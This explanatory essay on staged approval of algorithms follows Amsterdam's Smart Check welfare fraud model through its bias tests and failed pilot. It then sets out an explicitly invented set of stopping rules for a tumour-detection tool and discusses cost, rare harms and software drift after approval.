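Amsterdam's city government tested an AI system in stages and disclosed enough for outsiders to follow the process. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the experiment, based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistical analysis.

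In Amsterdam, a caseworker can send a suspicious welfare application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

#### The safeguards and the council's objections

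The designers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers chose a model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, officials also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, planned training to keep staff from trusting the model too much, and required an employee to check every flagged application. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

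The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, advises the city. The city first presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021, and the council's comments led the designers to drop age and use fewer variables. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. *Slimme Check* (2024), a record from Openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that it wanted the project stopped.

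#### The bias found before the pilot

The city first ran the model on 11 months of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which few organizations do, and found that their mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals.

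Whether the model was biased against foreigners depended partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the second measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a decision about values, and a developer who writes only "we tested for bias" on a form has made a similar decision without telling the committee.

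To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had made serious errors and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the rest. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened a gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the new version could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

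#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. Bias also returned, in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

The model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

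Accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city gave up the direct comparison between the model and caseworkers that it most needed.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the pilot, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had not yet dealt with.

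#### What the stages and the council contributed

The first test found a serious bias before it could affect anyone. Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination can only really be established after it has occurred. The test is a partial counterexample, because it showed whom the model would have treated unfairly. The city made its main mistake after the correction, when it apparently checked the new version only on data it already had. A second trial without consequences, on new applications, might well have revealed the reversal before anyone was investigated because of it.

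The Participation Council opposed the project two months before the first bias results, partly because of the risk of discrimination. The city would have saved money by listening. However, de Koning believed that the council would never have supported any version, and people who would reject every model can't help a city identify which ones will fail. The council also couldn't have known which groups the model would treat worse. Its objection about proportionality is stronger because it didn't depend on test results. If 97 of every 100 applicants are honest, even a decent model will flag many honest people.

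The city's register entry still describes Smart Check as treating groups more equally than the old process and choosing cases better than staff. Someone updated the page in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended in failure. The entry marks the model as out of use, but a committee in another city that relied on the description would be misled about how well the model worked.

### Stopping rules for a tumour detector

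A committee can avoid arguing about disappointing results by deciding in advance which results would stop the project. Suppose a hospital wants a tool that finds lung tumours on scans. The committee takes advice from a radiologist and a statistician, then adopts these invented rules:

| Stage | Test | The project stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Old scans | 100 known tumours from each of four age and sex groups, plus 1,000 clear scans | The tool misses more than 15 tumours in any group or flags more than 100 clear scans |
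| Silent trial | Six months of live scans with the output hidden | The tool misses more than one tumour in five, overall or in any group, or raises more than six false alarms per tumour found |
| Live pilot | Radiologists record their own reading of each of 10,000 scans before they see the output | They wrongly drop three tumours after seeing the output, or find fewer than ten extra ones by the end |
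| Full use | The latest 100 confirmed tumours, checked every three months | The tool misses more than 20 |

In the first test the tool misses 8, 7 and 6 tumours in three of the groups but 35 among women over 70. Overall it finds 344 of the 400 tumours, or 86%, which looks fine, but the committee stops the project because of the misses among older women. The developer trains the tool on more scans of older women and tests it again on scans it has never seen. The tool now misses 12 tumours in the worst group, and it moves on to the next stage.

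The silent trial covers 10,000 scans, 200 of which show tumours. The tool finds 170 of the tumours but raises 1,400 false alarms, or about eight for each tumour found. The developer discovers that the hospital has bought a new scanner, adjusts the tool and runs a second silent trial. This time the tool finds 165 of 200 tumours, meets the limit in every group and raises 660 false alarms, or four for each tumour found.

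During the live pilot, radiologists wrongly drop one tumour and find 14 that they would otherwise have missed. The committee approves full use.

Any member can apply these rules by comparing two numbers. Setting the limits is harder, because chance affects the results. A tool that truly misses 10% of tumours in every group would fail the first test about 15% of the time, while one that truly misses 25% in one group would pass about 1% of the time. A statistician can calculate these odds, but the whole committee should decide whether to risk rejecting a good tool or accepting a bad one.

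The rules work only if someone other than the developer does the counting, and if the hospital follows patients for long enough to find the tumours that both the tool and the radiologists missed. The committee must also refuse to change a limit after seeing the results, or it will soon accept 16 misses as close enough to the limit.

### Where staged approval struggles

#### Cost and delay

*AI as an intervention* acknowledges that testing AI on new patients is expensive, especially in randomized trials. A silent trial costs less because nobody's care changes, but a small hospital may still have to share the work with others.

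Delay can harm patients as well. In the invented example, the tool helps radiologists find 14 extra tumours in 10,000 scans. The two silent trials took a year and covered 20,000 scans, so radiologists might have found about 28 more tumours with the finished tool. But that tool didn't exist at the start of the year, and the earlier version would have overwhelmed them with false alarms. The committee could reasonably shorten the silent trial for a tool with little potential for harm.

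#### Pressure to continue

Each stage costs money, and people who have spent years on a project will usually see a poor result as a problem to fix. De Koning's request for another 12 months was sincere and may have been sensible, since raising the threshold would have solved part of the problem. But a team can ask for another year after any failure. A committee can limit this by allowing one correction and one repeat at each stage before the developer has to submit a new application.

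#### Harms that pilots miss

Suppose a tool seriously harms one patient in 5,000. A pilot of 1,600 cases, the size of Amsterdam's, would have a 73% chance of including no such patient. A pilot of 10,000 cases would still have about a 14% chance of including none, and staff might dismiss a single harmed patient as bad luck. Only monitoring during full use can detect harms this rare.

Small pilots also make bias hard to measure. If half of Amsterdam's 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 25 more women than men were wrongly flagged. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The city was probably right to worry, but the pilot was too small to show whether the model was biased.

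#### Software that changes after approval

A month after a committee approves a tool, the hospital may be using a different version. The MRCT Center advises reviewers to ask whether the software is "locked" or keeps learning, and to agree in advance on what would trigger a new review or a return to an earlier version that worked. This is practical for occasional updates, but a committee could not meet every time a model adjusts itself.

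*AEGIS* (2026) proposes automating part of the decision. Software checks each new version against fixed thresholds and approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. In a test with a sepsis model, signs of drift between sites led to a conditional approval, and a fall in performance led to a clinical review.

The system compares every version with a fixed standard as well as a minimum safe level, because small declines add up. If each update could be one percentage point less accurate than the last, a tool that started at 85% accuracy could fall to 75% after ten updates without any single update looking alarming. A lay committee could set the fixed standard when it first approves the tool and ask to see every version that falls below it.
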